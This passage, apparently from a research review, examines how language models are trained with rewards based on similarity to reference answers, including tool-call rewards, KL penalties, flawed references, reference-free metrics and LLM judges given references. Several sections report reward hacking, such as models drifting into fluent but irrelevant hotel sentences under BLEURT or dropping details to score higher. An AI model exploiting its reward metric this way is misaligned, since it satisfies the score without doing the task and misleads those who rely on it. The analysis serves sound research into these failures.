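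SWiRL, an existing method that scores each step separately, gave this call full marks because it was valid and relevant to the question. Training on such scores could teach a model to make easy, unnecessary calls. The similarity reward gave the call 0 because the reference answer simply stated the code and the number of runways. Ni and colleagues present this as a single example and don't report how often either reward makes such mistakes.

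When the reference contains tool calls, the reward is the total similarity of the matched calls divided by the number of distinct calls across the model's list and the reference's. The division works as a length penalty. If the reference has one call, a model that makes only that call earns 1, while a model that also makes an unnecessary call earns 0.5.

The smallest model scored 53.0 on ACEBench, a test of tool use, after training with the similarity reward. It scored 40.3 with SWiRL and 35.7 with a reward given only for a complete match. On a second benchmark, the similarity reward led SWiRL by 0.6 points. These tests measure tool use in general, so they can't show whether redundant calls became less common.

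Tool calls suit this kind of comparison because they have named parts that a program can check separately. But the reward compares text values by ROUGE-L, so it still has some of the usual problems of word overlap. A flight search for "New Orleans" would get half marks for the destination if the reference said "New York".

### Staying close to the starting model

The hotel sentences, repeated critiques and word lists were all departures from how the models wrote before reinforcement learning. The penalty that usually accompanies GRPO discourages such departures. With it, training maximises

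E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[R] is the expected reward, π₀ is the starting model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy π has moved from it. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each output y for prompt x is proportional to

π₀(y | x) exp(R(y)/β).

An output therefore becomes common only if its reward is high enough to make up for a low starting probability. In the shop example, leaving out the day gets a reward 1/42 (about 0.024) higher than naming one. With β at 0.1, the odds of "opens at nine" against "opens Monday at nine" rise by a factor of 1.27. With β at 0.01, they rise by a factor of 11, and with β at 0.001, by more than 20 billion. Very long training would approach these limits. GRPO reaches larger factors for the same β when it scales up small differences in reward.

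Ni and colleagues set the penalty's initial weight at 0.001. A penalty that weak could still block nonsense that the starting model would almost never write, if the nonsense earned only slightly more reward. It would do little to stop a model from dropping the day, because the starting model already gives short, vague answers often. Wang and colleagues describe an objective that includes this kind of penalty, and their judge still ended up repeating itself.

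A stronger penalty also discourages useful changes, because it depends only on how far the policy has moved. Kwiatkowski and colleagues faced this trade-off when they tried to stop their models' reasoning from disappearing.

### Checking with a different measure

In both the BLEURT and the critique experiments, the reward kept rising after the outputs had deteriorated, and other measures revealed the problem. BLEU fell to zero for the hotel sentences, and the judge's choices became less accurate as its critiques grew. The emotion experiment had no such check on its main task, because the reward and the test used the same formula.

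A second metric is a less useful check if it shares the first one's weaknesses. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together. COMET and UniTE share one such model, and training to maximise COMET raised both scores while BLEU fell by 15 per cent. They suggest that the translations kept the meaning of the references in different words. That is plausible, but the scores could also have changed this way if the translations exploited a weakness that COMET and UniTE share. Only people who read both languages could tell which explanation is right.

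Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw shared by all the metrics they compare. In the BLEURT case, reading a few outputs would have revealed the problem, since more than a third of the translations were about a hotel and a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have included one. The shop example would be harder to catch this way because "Opens at nine" is fluent, brief and true, and a reader would have to look at the customer's question to notice that it leaves out the day.

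## How the choice of reference limits what is learned

A model trained on similarity to reference answers can learn only what those answers contain, even if the similarity measure has no weaknesses to exploit. To isolate the effect of the references, Chang and colleagues kept BLEU as the measure and changed the references, first in a study of how often BLEU scores match human judgments and then in training.

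The study used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a request to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Language models wrote reference answers to 889 of these requests, and BLEU scored both chatbot answers against them. With five references per request, the higher-scoring answer was the one the user voted for 74.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 65.1 per cent for always choosing the longer answer.

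Reward models, which used no reference, did slightly better than BLEU. One with 8 billion parameters agreed with users 76.7 per cent of the time. For one with 27 billion, the paper gives 75.6 per cent in its introduction and 77.6 per cent in its main text, which puts BLEU either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With 889 requests, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A gap of 1.4 points would be hard to distinguish from chance, while 3.4 points suggests a real difference.

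### Quality, length and number

With a single reference from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet or from GPT-4o, BLEU matched users' preferences over 72 per cent of the time. With one from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the figure fell to 60.9 per cent, which is worse than choosing the longer answer. The conversations date from 2023, so the newer and stronger models probably wrote better answers than most of the chatbots did. Closeness to the reference is a fair sign of quality when the reference is much better than the answers being judged, but not when it is worse.

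Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above Claude on Chatbot Arena, yet with its answers as references, BLEU's agreement with users was only 69.5 per cent. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the chatbot answers, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. The correlation between the difference in length between references and answers and BLEU's agreement with users was −0.78. Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched word sequences that they obscure the informative matches.

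Agreement rose with the number of references, up to five. But the references were added in a fixed order that began with Gemini and reached Claude only fourth, so the larger sets also contained more suitable references. One Claude reference already gave over 72 per cent agreement, so using five references instead added at most about two points. In a larger sample of 18,219 conversations, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because people write equivalent expressions in different ways.

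The training experiment used Qwen2.5-7B and 1,000 hard prompts. The table shows the average over the same four benchmarks as in the main BLEU experiments.

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Existing dataset, written by people and models | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt: the dataset's and four models' | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
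| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| No training | 34.3 |

Adding four references per prompt didn't improve on using only the dataset's own. Agreement with users also poorly predicted which references would produce a good model. The paper reports a correlation of 0.34 and calls it moderately strong, but with only five reference models, a correlation at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time.

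Gemini's references produced almost no gain, and their length may again be the reason. They averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 in training. If the two counts are comparable, BLEU's brevity penalty would have cut the score of even the longest permitted answer by about a quarter against a Gemini reference of average length. Longer answers would then score higher, whatever their content. Chang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

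### When many answers are right

Suppose someone asks for a gift idea for a gardener. Gloves, bulbs, a bird feeder and a book about roses are all good answers, and a bag of road salt is a bad one. The only reference is "gloves", and only an exact match earns a reward. If a GRPO group contains each of these five answers once, "gloves" gets an advantage of 2 and the others get −0.5 each, so training penalises bulbs as much as road salt. If all four good answers were references and matching any of them earned the reward, each good answer would get 0.5 and road salt would get −2.

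Adding references can also raise the score of a wrong answer, because BLEU pools the references' word sequences. Suppose two routes lead to a station, and the references are "Turn left at the church" and "Turn right at the bank". The wrong directions "Turn left at the bank" score 0.67 against the first reference alone but 0.84 against both, since nearly every sequence in them occurs in one reference or the other. Scoring the candidate against each reference separately and taking the highest score would keep the score at 0.67.

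Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, tried to preserve variety with only one reference. They started from RLPR, which rewards r(a*), the mean probability of the reference answer's tokens after the model's reasoning. DARL computes the same mean for the model's own answer, r(a), and takes the gap

Δ = max(r(a*) − r(a), 0).

The reward is then

R = 0.99 r(a*) + 0.01 Δ,

but the second term counts only if Δ is at most a tenth of r(a*). The model therefore earns a bonus for an answer that is slightly less probable than the reference. The idea is that if both answers are probable after the same reasoning, they probably mean the same thing and differ only in wording. That isn't always so. A model that is unsure whether a count is 14 or 13 may give both a similar probability, and the wrong one could then earn the bonus.

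On Qwen2.5-7B, DARL averaged 51.3 over six reasoning benchmarks, and RLPR averaged 50.0. Over seven benchmarks of logic puzzles, programming and writing, DARL averaged 46.5 and RLPR 37.0. On the writing benchmark alone, DARL scored 70.9 and RLPR 67.5.

Most of the larger gain seems to come from something other than the bonus. Huang and colleagues also trained a version without the bonus and tested it on three of the seven benchmarks. It averaged 59.2, compared with 52.8 for RLPR's published scores on those three and 62.6 for full DARL. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore appeared without the bonus. The remaining 3.4 points are still surprising, because the bonus is at most about a thousandth of the main reward. GRPO can magnify such a small difference only when the main rewards in a group are almost equal, so some of the gain may be variation between training runs.

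DARL also addresses only part of the problem. To measure diversity, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3 reword each reference answer without changing its meaning, and DARL gave these paraphrases a higher probability than RLPR did. This would help with "gardening gloves" when the reference is "gloves", but it doesn't show that the model would keep suggesting a different answer, such as bulbs.

### Wrong references

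One example in the DARL paper has a slightly wrong reference answer. It gives the wavelength of a photon with an energy of 8 electronvolts as 154.55 nanometres, but the correct value is about 154.98. RLPR's answer of 155 nanometres and DARL's equivalent answer in metres are both more accurate than the reference.

Some datasets contain far more serious errors. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them, and had to correct 372 (62 per cent). A separate team had corrected 161 of the 498 examples (32.3 per cent) in a BIRD test set.

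Earlier work by Rulin Shao and colleagues had suggested that such errors might not matter much. In 2025, they trained a Qwen mathematics model entirely on wrong answers and reported accuracy within 5 per cent of that from correct ones. The wrong answers were the model's own answers that disagreed with the reference. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them and found that eight were right, either because the question had several valid answers and the dataset stored only one, or because the checker had missed an equivalent form.

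A full check removed 16.4 per cent of these supposedly wrong answers, including 9.0 per cent where the reference was incomplete. These rates apply only to questions where the model and the reference disagreed, so the rate in the whole dataset is probably lower. When Zhu and Kang trained a model on the remaining answers, its accuracy was 8.5 to 10.0 per cent lower than with correct references, depending on the test. The model did no better than one rewarded for putting any answer in a box. Training with random whole numbers as references left the model worse than before.

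The BIRD results are more relevant to ordinary practice because people made the errors unintentionally. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the original 600 examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 per cent lower than training on the corrected ones.

The harm a wrong reference does depends partly on whether the model ever gives that answer. If it never does, an exact-match reward is 0 for every candidate, and the model learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes does, training reinforces the error. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases using Qwen3-4B and 800 mathematics problems. The table shows average scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The untrained model averaged 24.8.

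| Share of wrong references | Answers the model is unlikely to give | Answers the model gave itself |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

In the middle column, 80 correct references were enough to raise the score by more than 11 points. When the wrong references were the model's own errors, the score finished below its starting point once 90 per cent of the references were wrong.

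BLEU and embedding similarity almost always give the candidates different scores, so a wrong reference can't be harmless in this way. Training moves the policy towards the wrong text even if the policy would never write it in full.

### Where the experiments disagree

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It replaced correct references with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which should be a harmful kind of error. In most settings, performance stayed close to that of clean training with up to 30 per cent of references wrong. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 per cent in mathematics and science, but Llama's performance deteriorated at 50 per cent, as did Qwen's on graph problems.

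Zhu and Kang conclude instead that no level of error is safe. The conflict is partly about wording. They measured a loss of 1.5 per cent with a tenth of the references wrong, which another team might well describe as close to clean training. The results at 70 per cent are harder to reconcile. The experiment that showed more tolerance of errors may have included some "wrong" answers that were right, the same flaw that Zhu and Kang found in Shao's data, but nobody seems to have checked.

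The choice of model also matters. Gupta and Joshi suggest that random rewards may have helped a Qwen mathematics model so much because it had probably already seen the common test MATH-500, and almost any training might help it recall the answers. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model reconstructed the rest for 54.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation, as does *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which found that incorrect rewards raised the scores of Qwen3-8B but not those of Llama or OLMo-2, an openly documented model.

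Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different stages of its original training, on the same outputs with the same random rewards. The results differed, so something about the model must matter. A model that improves on wrong references may therefore have learned nothing from them, and results from one model are a poor guide to how much error another will tolerate.

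Better algorithms have not yet solved the problem of wrong references. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* proposes adjusting the training updates to account for known error rates. Zhu and Kang tested one version with the true error rates and found no consistent benefit. The method treats errors as random, but a wrong reference leads to the same wrong answer being rewarded every time the question comes up.

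### Whether a model can surpass its references

A model can become more accurate than the short answers it learns from. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, half the references were wrong, yet the model's most common answer was right on just over 60 per cent of the training questions. What it learned from the correct references also helped it with the other questions.

Their theory gives two main conditions for this. The model must start out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong reference, and the share of wrong references must stay below

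ρ = γG₁ / (γG₁ + G₂).

Here G₁ and G₂ are the average sizes of the advantages from correct and wrong references, and γ measures how far learning on one question carries over to another. If the advantages are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is one-third. The advantages are not equally large when the references repeat errors the model already tends to make. That may be why Zhu and Kang, who used the model's own wrong answers, found so much damage.

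Yang and colleagues then let the model correct its references. Their method replaces a reference with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same and become more frequent during training. When half of the references were wrong, this correction raised the benchmark average from 35.5 to 41.9. When 90 per cent were wrong, the average reached only 25.1, about the same as without training. Using the model's most common answers from the start, with no references, gave 36.9, slightly better than using half-wrong references without correction.

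*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives some reason to trust common answers. When a small Qwen model attempted each problem 64 times, its frequent answers were mostly right, its rare ones mostly wrong, and those in between mixed. But a widespread misconception also produces a frequent, stable answer, and the method could then replace a correct reference with a wrong one.

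A short, correct reference does not limit the quality of the reasoning. If the reference is 14, a model that answers 14 earns full marks whether it listed every case or used a better method than the question's author had in mind. In Zhu and Kang's tests, the model trained on correct references solved 4.6 to 16.6 per cent more problems over several attempts than the other versions, although the reward depended only on final answers.

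When full texts are compared, the reference itself gets the highest possible score. If the reference is a sound but dull explanation of tides, a clearer explanation with a better example will score lower than a copy, so a policy that can already write the better version loses reward by doing so.

This limit applies to the similarity score, but a model can still surpass the writer of its references on other measures. On the benchmarks that Chang and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.9 after training on references written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 40.1. Qwen's lead was slight, since it was ahead on two benchmarks and about one point behind on the other two. As in the main BLEU experiments, much of its score probably came from abilities it had before this training.

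### References written by a stronger model

When a stronger model writes the references, learning from similarity becomes partly distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's outputs. Chang and colleagues present BLEU as a cheap replacement for a reward model, and they spent only about $350 on new references for 50,000 prompts. But the models that wrote those references were very expensive to build, and their developers had probably trained them using human preferences. Training with BLEU transfers some of what those models learned about good answers, without anyone having to collect the preferences again.

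The student can also inherit the stronger model's mistakes. If many people write the references, some of their errors will differ and partly cancel out over thousands of prompts. A single model is more likely to repeat the same error wherever the subject comes up, and similarity training would reinforce it each time.

Distillation works only while a better model exists to copy. Developers of the most capable models would instead need experts to write full reference answers, and those experts must still be able to write better answers than the model.

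## Evaluation with and without a reference

If a model writes better answers than anyone who could supply references, developers have less reason to compare its outputs with references and can instead score each output against the prompt alone. Researchers call this reference-free evaluation or, in translation, quality estimation. It avoids several weaknesses of reference answers, but critics argue that nobody should use it to measure progress.

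### The case for doing without references

Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki point out in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) that references are expensive, because people have to write and check them and many tasks need several. The problem is worse in conversation, where a good reply can take the discussion in almost any direction.

A reference-free metric also works while a system is in use, when there is no reference. A translation company can use one to flag translations that need correction, or to pick the best of several candidates.

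Even professional references can be worse than the outputs. At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, people rate both the competing systems' translations and the reference translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the references ranked between 9th and 13th out of about 20 for English into Russian, English into Chinese and Czech into German. A metric that rewards closeness to such a reference can penalise a translation for the ways it improves on the reference.

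### A metric that is also a generator

The best-known objection comes from Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. A translation model gives a score θ(x, y) to each possible translation y of a source text x, then searches for the translation with the highest score. A reference-free metric M(x, y) takes the same two inputs and also returns a number. One can therefore run the search on the metric instead:

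g(x) = the y that maximises M(x, y).

A translation system that searches for the output y with the highest score under a reference-free metric M(x, y), where x is the source text, gets the best possible score by definition. If researchers measured progress with M, they would already know the best system, and the only work left would be to make the search more efficient. A reference-based metric M(x, y, y*) doesn't allow this search while the system is in use, because the system doesn't have the reference y*.

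Deutsch and colleagues tested whether the search works in practice on three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so they had that model translate. COMET-QE was trained on human ratings. For this metric, they had another system write a list of translations and picked the one with the highest score. QuestEval generates questions from an article and its summary and checks whether the questions from each text can be answered using the other. For this metric, they built summaries by repeatedly adding whichever sentence of the article raised the score most.

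These outputs scored higher than every competing system on the metric used to choose them. For German-to-English translation, the best COMET-QE score rose from 0.347 to 0.478. But when Deutsch and colleagues scored the same outputs with reference-based metrics, the results were often average or worse.

One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but has a bad hangover. The word for hangover, *Kater*, also means a tomcat, and the translation that Prism-src scored highest says he has a powerful cat. It scored −0.4, while the human translation, which mentions a hangover, scored −1.6 (higher is better). The model behind Prism-src assigns a higher probability to its own mistake than to the correct translation.

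Deutsch and colleagues then used the outputs that each metric scored highest as reference answers. They measured how similar every competing system's outputs were to these pseudo-references and correlated that similarity with the system's score on the original metric. With BERTScore as the similarity measure, the correlation was 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. With a different measure, it was 0.88 for QuestEval. On this view, a reference-free metric still measures similarity to a reference, but the reference is a text that the metric would score highly and that nobody has checked.

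### How much the argument proves

The equivalence holds for any function of the input and the output, however good. An expert translator who rates translations without a reference also has a favourite translation of each sentence, and a perfect search would find it. This would be no objection to the expert's ratings, because the favourite would be excellent. The argument therefore counts against a metric only if the metric gives its highest scores to bad outputs, and one has to test each metric to find out.

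For Prism-src, the metric and the generator are the same model, so mishandling a word affects both the translation and its score. Deutsch and colleagues accept that COMET-QE's bias towards machine output may be less severe, because its training data included human ratings of both human and machine translations.

The high correlations are also weaker evidence of bias than they look. Good translations of a sentence tend to resemble each other, so a better system will usually be closer to any competent translation, including a pseudo-reference, even if the metric has no bias towards its own outputs. In 2021, Sweta Agrawal and colleagues studied Prism-src and found no sign that similarity to its outputs distorted its rankings. Ito and colleagues add that, in the same study, a translation model could correctly rank systems that were better than itself on average. Deutsch and colleagues reply that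 the bias exists even if that study didn't find that it harmed the rankings.

Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't afford new human ratings, so they judged the quality of the optimised outputs mainly by BLEURT and ROUGE, which measure closeness to a reference. A supporter of reference-free evaluation could also object to this evidence, because it assumes that closeness to a reference matters.

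The human text is not always better, either. In another of their examples, a German sports report says that a team defended against Mainz with everything it had. The translation the metric scored highest renders the idiom literally, as defending "with man and mouse", which is wrong. But the human reference leaves out Mainz, so it deserved to lose some marks. Nearly all the summarisation systems scored above the human summaries on QuestEval, which the paper treats as a bias against human writing. The human summaries come from CNN/DailyMail, the news dataset whose references did badly when Lee and colleagues checked them against the articles. Since QuestEval compares a summary with its article, some of the low scores were probably correct.

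Deutsch and colleagues criticize reference-free metrics but would still keep them as diagnostic tools and for properties that a reference doesn't help to assess, such as whether a text is fluent or a summary is faithful to its source. They object to treating a higher score as the goal.

### Learned metrics that use a reference

A hidden reference protects a metric from direct search, but a system can approximate it with a method called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system writes N candidates, treats each in turn as a stand-in for the reference, and outputs the candidate with the highest average score,

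(1/N) Σ M(x, y, yⱼ),

where the yⱼ are the system's own candidates. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that this can bias outputs towards a reference-based metric. They maintain that a reference-free metric is more exposed, because a system can optimise the exact score rather than an estimate.

During training, even that difference disappears, because the training program has the references and can compute the exact reward. The important factor is then how much the score depends on the reference. If M(x, y, y*) hardly changes when y* changes, the same output can score well against every reference, and the metric is effectively reference-free. BLEURT, for example, gave high scores to sentences about a hotel whatever the reference was. BLEU can't fail this way because it gives a score of 0 to any text that shares no word sequences with the reference.

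The objection therefore applies to a learned reference-based metric to the extent that the metric relies on what it has learned about good text. A metric that relies entirely on the reference avoids this problem, but it cannot detect errors in the reference.

### What the translation contests found

WMT25, the 2025 contest, tested metrics of both kinds against human ratings. Its source texts were longer and deliberately harder than in earlier years. The table shows selected averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The system score measures how well a metric agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better, and the passage score does the same for two translations of the same passage.

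| Metric | Uses a reference | System score | Passage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | No | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER-No-Ref | No | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| YiSi-1 | Yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | No | 0.681 | 0.524 |
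| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 |

GPT-4.1, without a reference, was best at comparing systems. But it was worse than chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, at comparing two translations of the same passage. YiSi-1, which compares word embeddings much as BERTScore does, was best at this. Comparing translations of the same passage is more relevant to training, because GRPO compares candidates for the same prompt. The strong results for chrF and BLEU surprised Lavie and colleagues, since learned metrics had done better in recent years. They suspect that the harder, longer texts and wider range of languages contributed, but have no firm explanation.

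The two versions of MetricX-25 give one of the cleaner comparisons, and the version with a reference did better on both measures. The results for TASER, which uses OpenAI's o3 model, are harder to interpret because TASER-Ref also beat TASER-No-Ref on the two language pairs that had no references, by 0.738 to 0.710 for systems and 0.528 to 0.493 for passages. Something other than the reference must explain part of its lead.

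CometKiwi's performance depends heavily on the test. In Gehrmann's experiment, this small reference-free metric picked the better translation more often than GPT-4o did from English into Chinese, but clearly less often from Chinese into English. At WMT25, its system score was barely above the 0.509 of a control metric that received only the source text, not the translations. A second control, which received only the translation, scored higher than CometKiwi on both measures.

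Some of the competing translation systems had used metrics in training or to choose among their outputs. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that automatic rankings might favour systems that choose outputs by quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. Lavie and colleagues tested this effect by repeating the comparison with only the systems unlikely to have been tuned on a metric.

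COMET-22's system score, which uses a reference, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and CometKiwi's, which does not, rose from 0.526 to 0.551. MetricX-25 rose from 0.681 to 0.747 without a reference and from 0.727 to 0.749 with one. BLEU and chrF hardly changed. The reference did not protect COMET-22, which is what one would expect if systems can exploit any learned metric, but it may have given MetricX-25 some protection. The largest rise, 0.112, was for the control metric that receives only the translation. Probably no one trained a system on that metric, so the tuned systems may have learned habits that several learned metrics score too highly.

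Lavie and colleagues compared the three language pairs whose references people ranked low with five whose references people ranked above every system. With poor references, system scores fell by about 0.15 for BLEU and chrF and by 0.16 for YiSi-1, but by only 0.04 for COMET-22. Several reference-free judges did better on those three pairs, including Qwen2.5-7B, which gained 0.18. Part of that gain may come from the languages, since Russian, Chinese and German are well represented in language models' training text.

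A reference also didn't guarantee that a metric would detect a very bad translation. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric identified translations that people had rated below 10 out of 100. On the Serbian texts, F1 was 86 per cent for a second human rater, 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and only 17 per cent for chrF. chrF's low score is hard to explain, because Latin text should share very few characters with a Cyrillic reference.

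Professional translators wrote the references for the 2025 contest from scratch. The references for the 2026 contest, whose results are due at a conference at the end of October, are corrected machine translations or synthetic texts, and metrics need not use them (WMT26, 2026). These references are cheaper, but a corrected machine translation will often keep the machine's phrasing. Scoring translations by their similarity to it could then favour systems similar to the one that produced the draft. Deutsch and colleagues attribute the same bias to reference-free metrics.

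### Giving an LLM judge a reference

An LLM judge can use a reference answer without measuring overlap with it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps. They gave 11 open models pairs of answers from five datasets and counted how often each model picked the answer people preferred. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, because judges can favour an answer for its position. GPT-4o wrote the references.

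One of the datasets is adversarial. It has 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks attractive, perhaps because of its tone or formatting, but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Instructions to the judge | All five datasets | Adversarial dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the better answer, with no reference | 73.7 | 67.8 |
| Pick the better answer, with a reference but little guidance on using it | 74.0 | 66.3 |
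| Pick the answer more similar to the reference | 77.7 | 74.1 |
| Pick the better answer, using the reference as an aid | 79.1 | 74.9 |

Adding a reference to the prompt made almost no difference by itself. The judge did best when told to check facts against the reference and to consider how closely each answer matched the reference's way of fulfilling the request. Asking only for similarity achieved most of the same gain, which suggests that closeness to a good reference is a useful guide when the judge is capable.

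The size of the gain is a little uncertain, because the paper's results for individual judges average 75.8 per cent without a reference and 80.0 with one as an aid, an improvement of 4.2 points rather than 5.4. The weakest judges gained most. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2 to 69.6 per cent, while Llama-3.1-70B went from 85.6 to 85.9 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got slightly worse.

The judges also agreed with each other more often, in 81.4 per cent of cases compared with 76.6. Accuracy rose too, which matters because a bad reference could increase agreement by misleading all the judges in the same way.

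The instructions have a drawback that might not show up in these averages. They describe the reference as factually correct and tell the judge to discourage content that goes beyond it. If an answer adds a useful warning that the reference omits, a judge that follows the instructions will count the warning against it.

### When the judge or the reference is wrong

A reference is most useful when the judge can't answer the question itself. Suppose a judge has to decide whether 13 or 14 multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in 3. If it makes the same counting mistake that led to the answer 13, it will prefer that answer. Given 14 as the reference, it only has to compare two numbers. In 2025, Michael Krumdick and colleagues found that LLM judges graded less reliably on questions they couldn't answer themselves, and recommended giving them correct answers written by people.

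But if the reference is 13, even a judge that could have solved the problem may mark the correct answer wrong. Shi and colleagues provide some evidence of this. When GPT-4o judged with references it had written itself, telling it to pick the answer more similar to the reference lowered its accuracy over the five datasets from 86.8 to 84.6 per cent, while letting it use the reference as an aid gave 87.6 per cent. A reference written by the judge adds little that the judge didn't already know, so a strict instruction to match it mainly makes the judge favour answers that share the reference's accidental features.

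People then corrected some of GPT-4o's references for the adversarial dataset. With the original references, judging by similarity was less accurate than judging without a reference, by 1.2 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 0.4 points with Llama-3.1-70B. With the corrected references, it was more accurate than judging without one, by 0.5 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with Llama-3.1-70B. These differences are small, since one point is about three of the 319 pairs, but they are in the direction we would expect if flawed references mislead judges.

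The benefit of correcting references is less clear for judges that use them only as an aid. Shi and colleagues report that the corrections raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 86.8 to 88.4 per cent. But elsewhere in the paper they report 88.9 per cent with uncorrected references on the same dataset, which would mean that the corrections did not improve accuracy.

Weak references seem to do little harm when the judge is free to disagree with them. With references from Tulu-2-7B, an older and much smaller model, Llama-3.1-70B scored 83.4 per cent over four datasets. The paper's text gives its score without references as 80.3 per cent, but the table gives 83.2. The 80.3 figure matches Llama's result on the adversarial dataset alone, so it is probably a mistake, and the weak references probably made almost no difference.

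### Training on the judge's choices

Shi and colleagues then used reference-guided judging to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B with some prior fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, wrote reference answers to 60,000 instructions for about $40. Each model first learned to copy these answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then wrote five new answers to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself. Direct preference optimization trained it on the best and worst of the five.

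For comparison, the researchers repeated the second stage with other ways of choosing the best and worst answers, including ROUGE, BERTScore and a reward model called ArmoRM. They discussed BLEU, which Chang and colleagues had used, but didn't test it. The table shows scores on two benchmarks that compare a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
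|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| SFT on the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

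Giving the judge references added an average of 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard across the two models. Self-judging with and without references started from the same SFT models, so the comparison is a fair test of the references' effect. But the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of two to three points, so Qwen's 2.3-point gain there could be due to chance. Much of the improvement from the method, which Shi and colleagues call self-improvement, came from copying DeepSeek-V3.

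ROUGE and BERTScore also raised every score, although they had lowered GPT-4's ratings when Li and colleagues used them as rewards. Better references may again explain the difference, since SFT on DeepSeek-V3's answers more than doubled Llama's AlpacaEval score. The advantage of a judge over plain similarity depends on the benchmark. Llama did almost as well on Arena-Hard with BERTScore as with a judge that had no reference, but on AlpacaEval it scored nearly 9 points lower with BERTScore.

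When the researchers took references from the weaker GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3, the benefit for Llama became erratic. Judging with references beat judging without them by only 1.8 points on AlpacaEval but by 16.6 on Arena-Hard, more than three times the gain with the better references. It seems more likely that results vary considerably from one training run to another than that worse references help more. If so, the gains of 5.3 and 3.6 points are also rough estimates.

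References helped most with coding and mathematics, where a judge can use them to detect definite errors. The benefit on creative tasks was smaller for Qwen but still considerable for Llama. All these results come from LLM judges, so they don't show whether people would notice the improvement.

### Combining both kinds of score

The two kinds of score fail in different ways, so developers can combine them. Suppose a reward model scores the four drug answers from 0 to 10. It gives 2 to the incorrect answer A ("not safe"), 8 to the correct paraphrase B, 6 to C ("The drug is safe for children") and 4 to D ("It is safe"). BLEU gives A 0.60, C 0.72 and the other two 0. Adding the raw scores leaves the reward model's ranking unchanged because its range is much wider than BLEU's.

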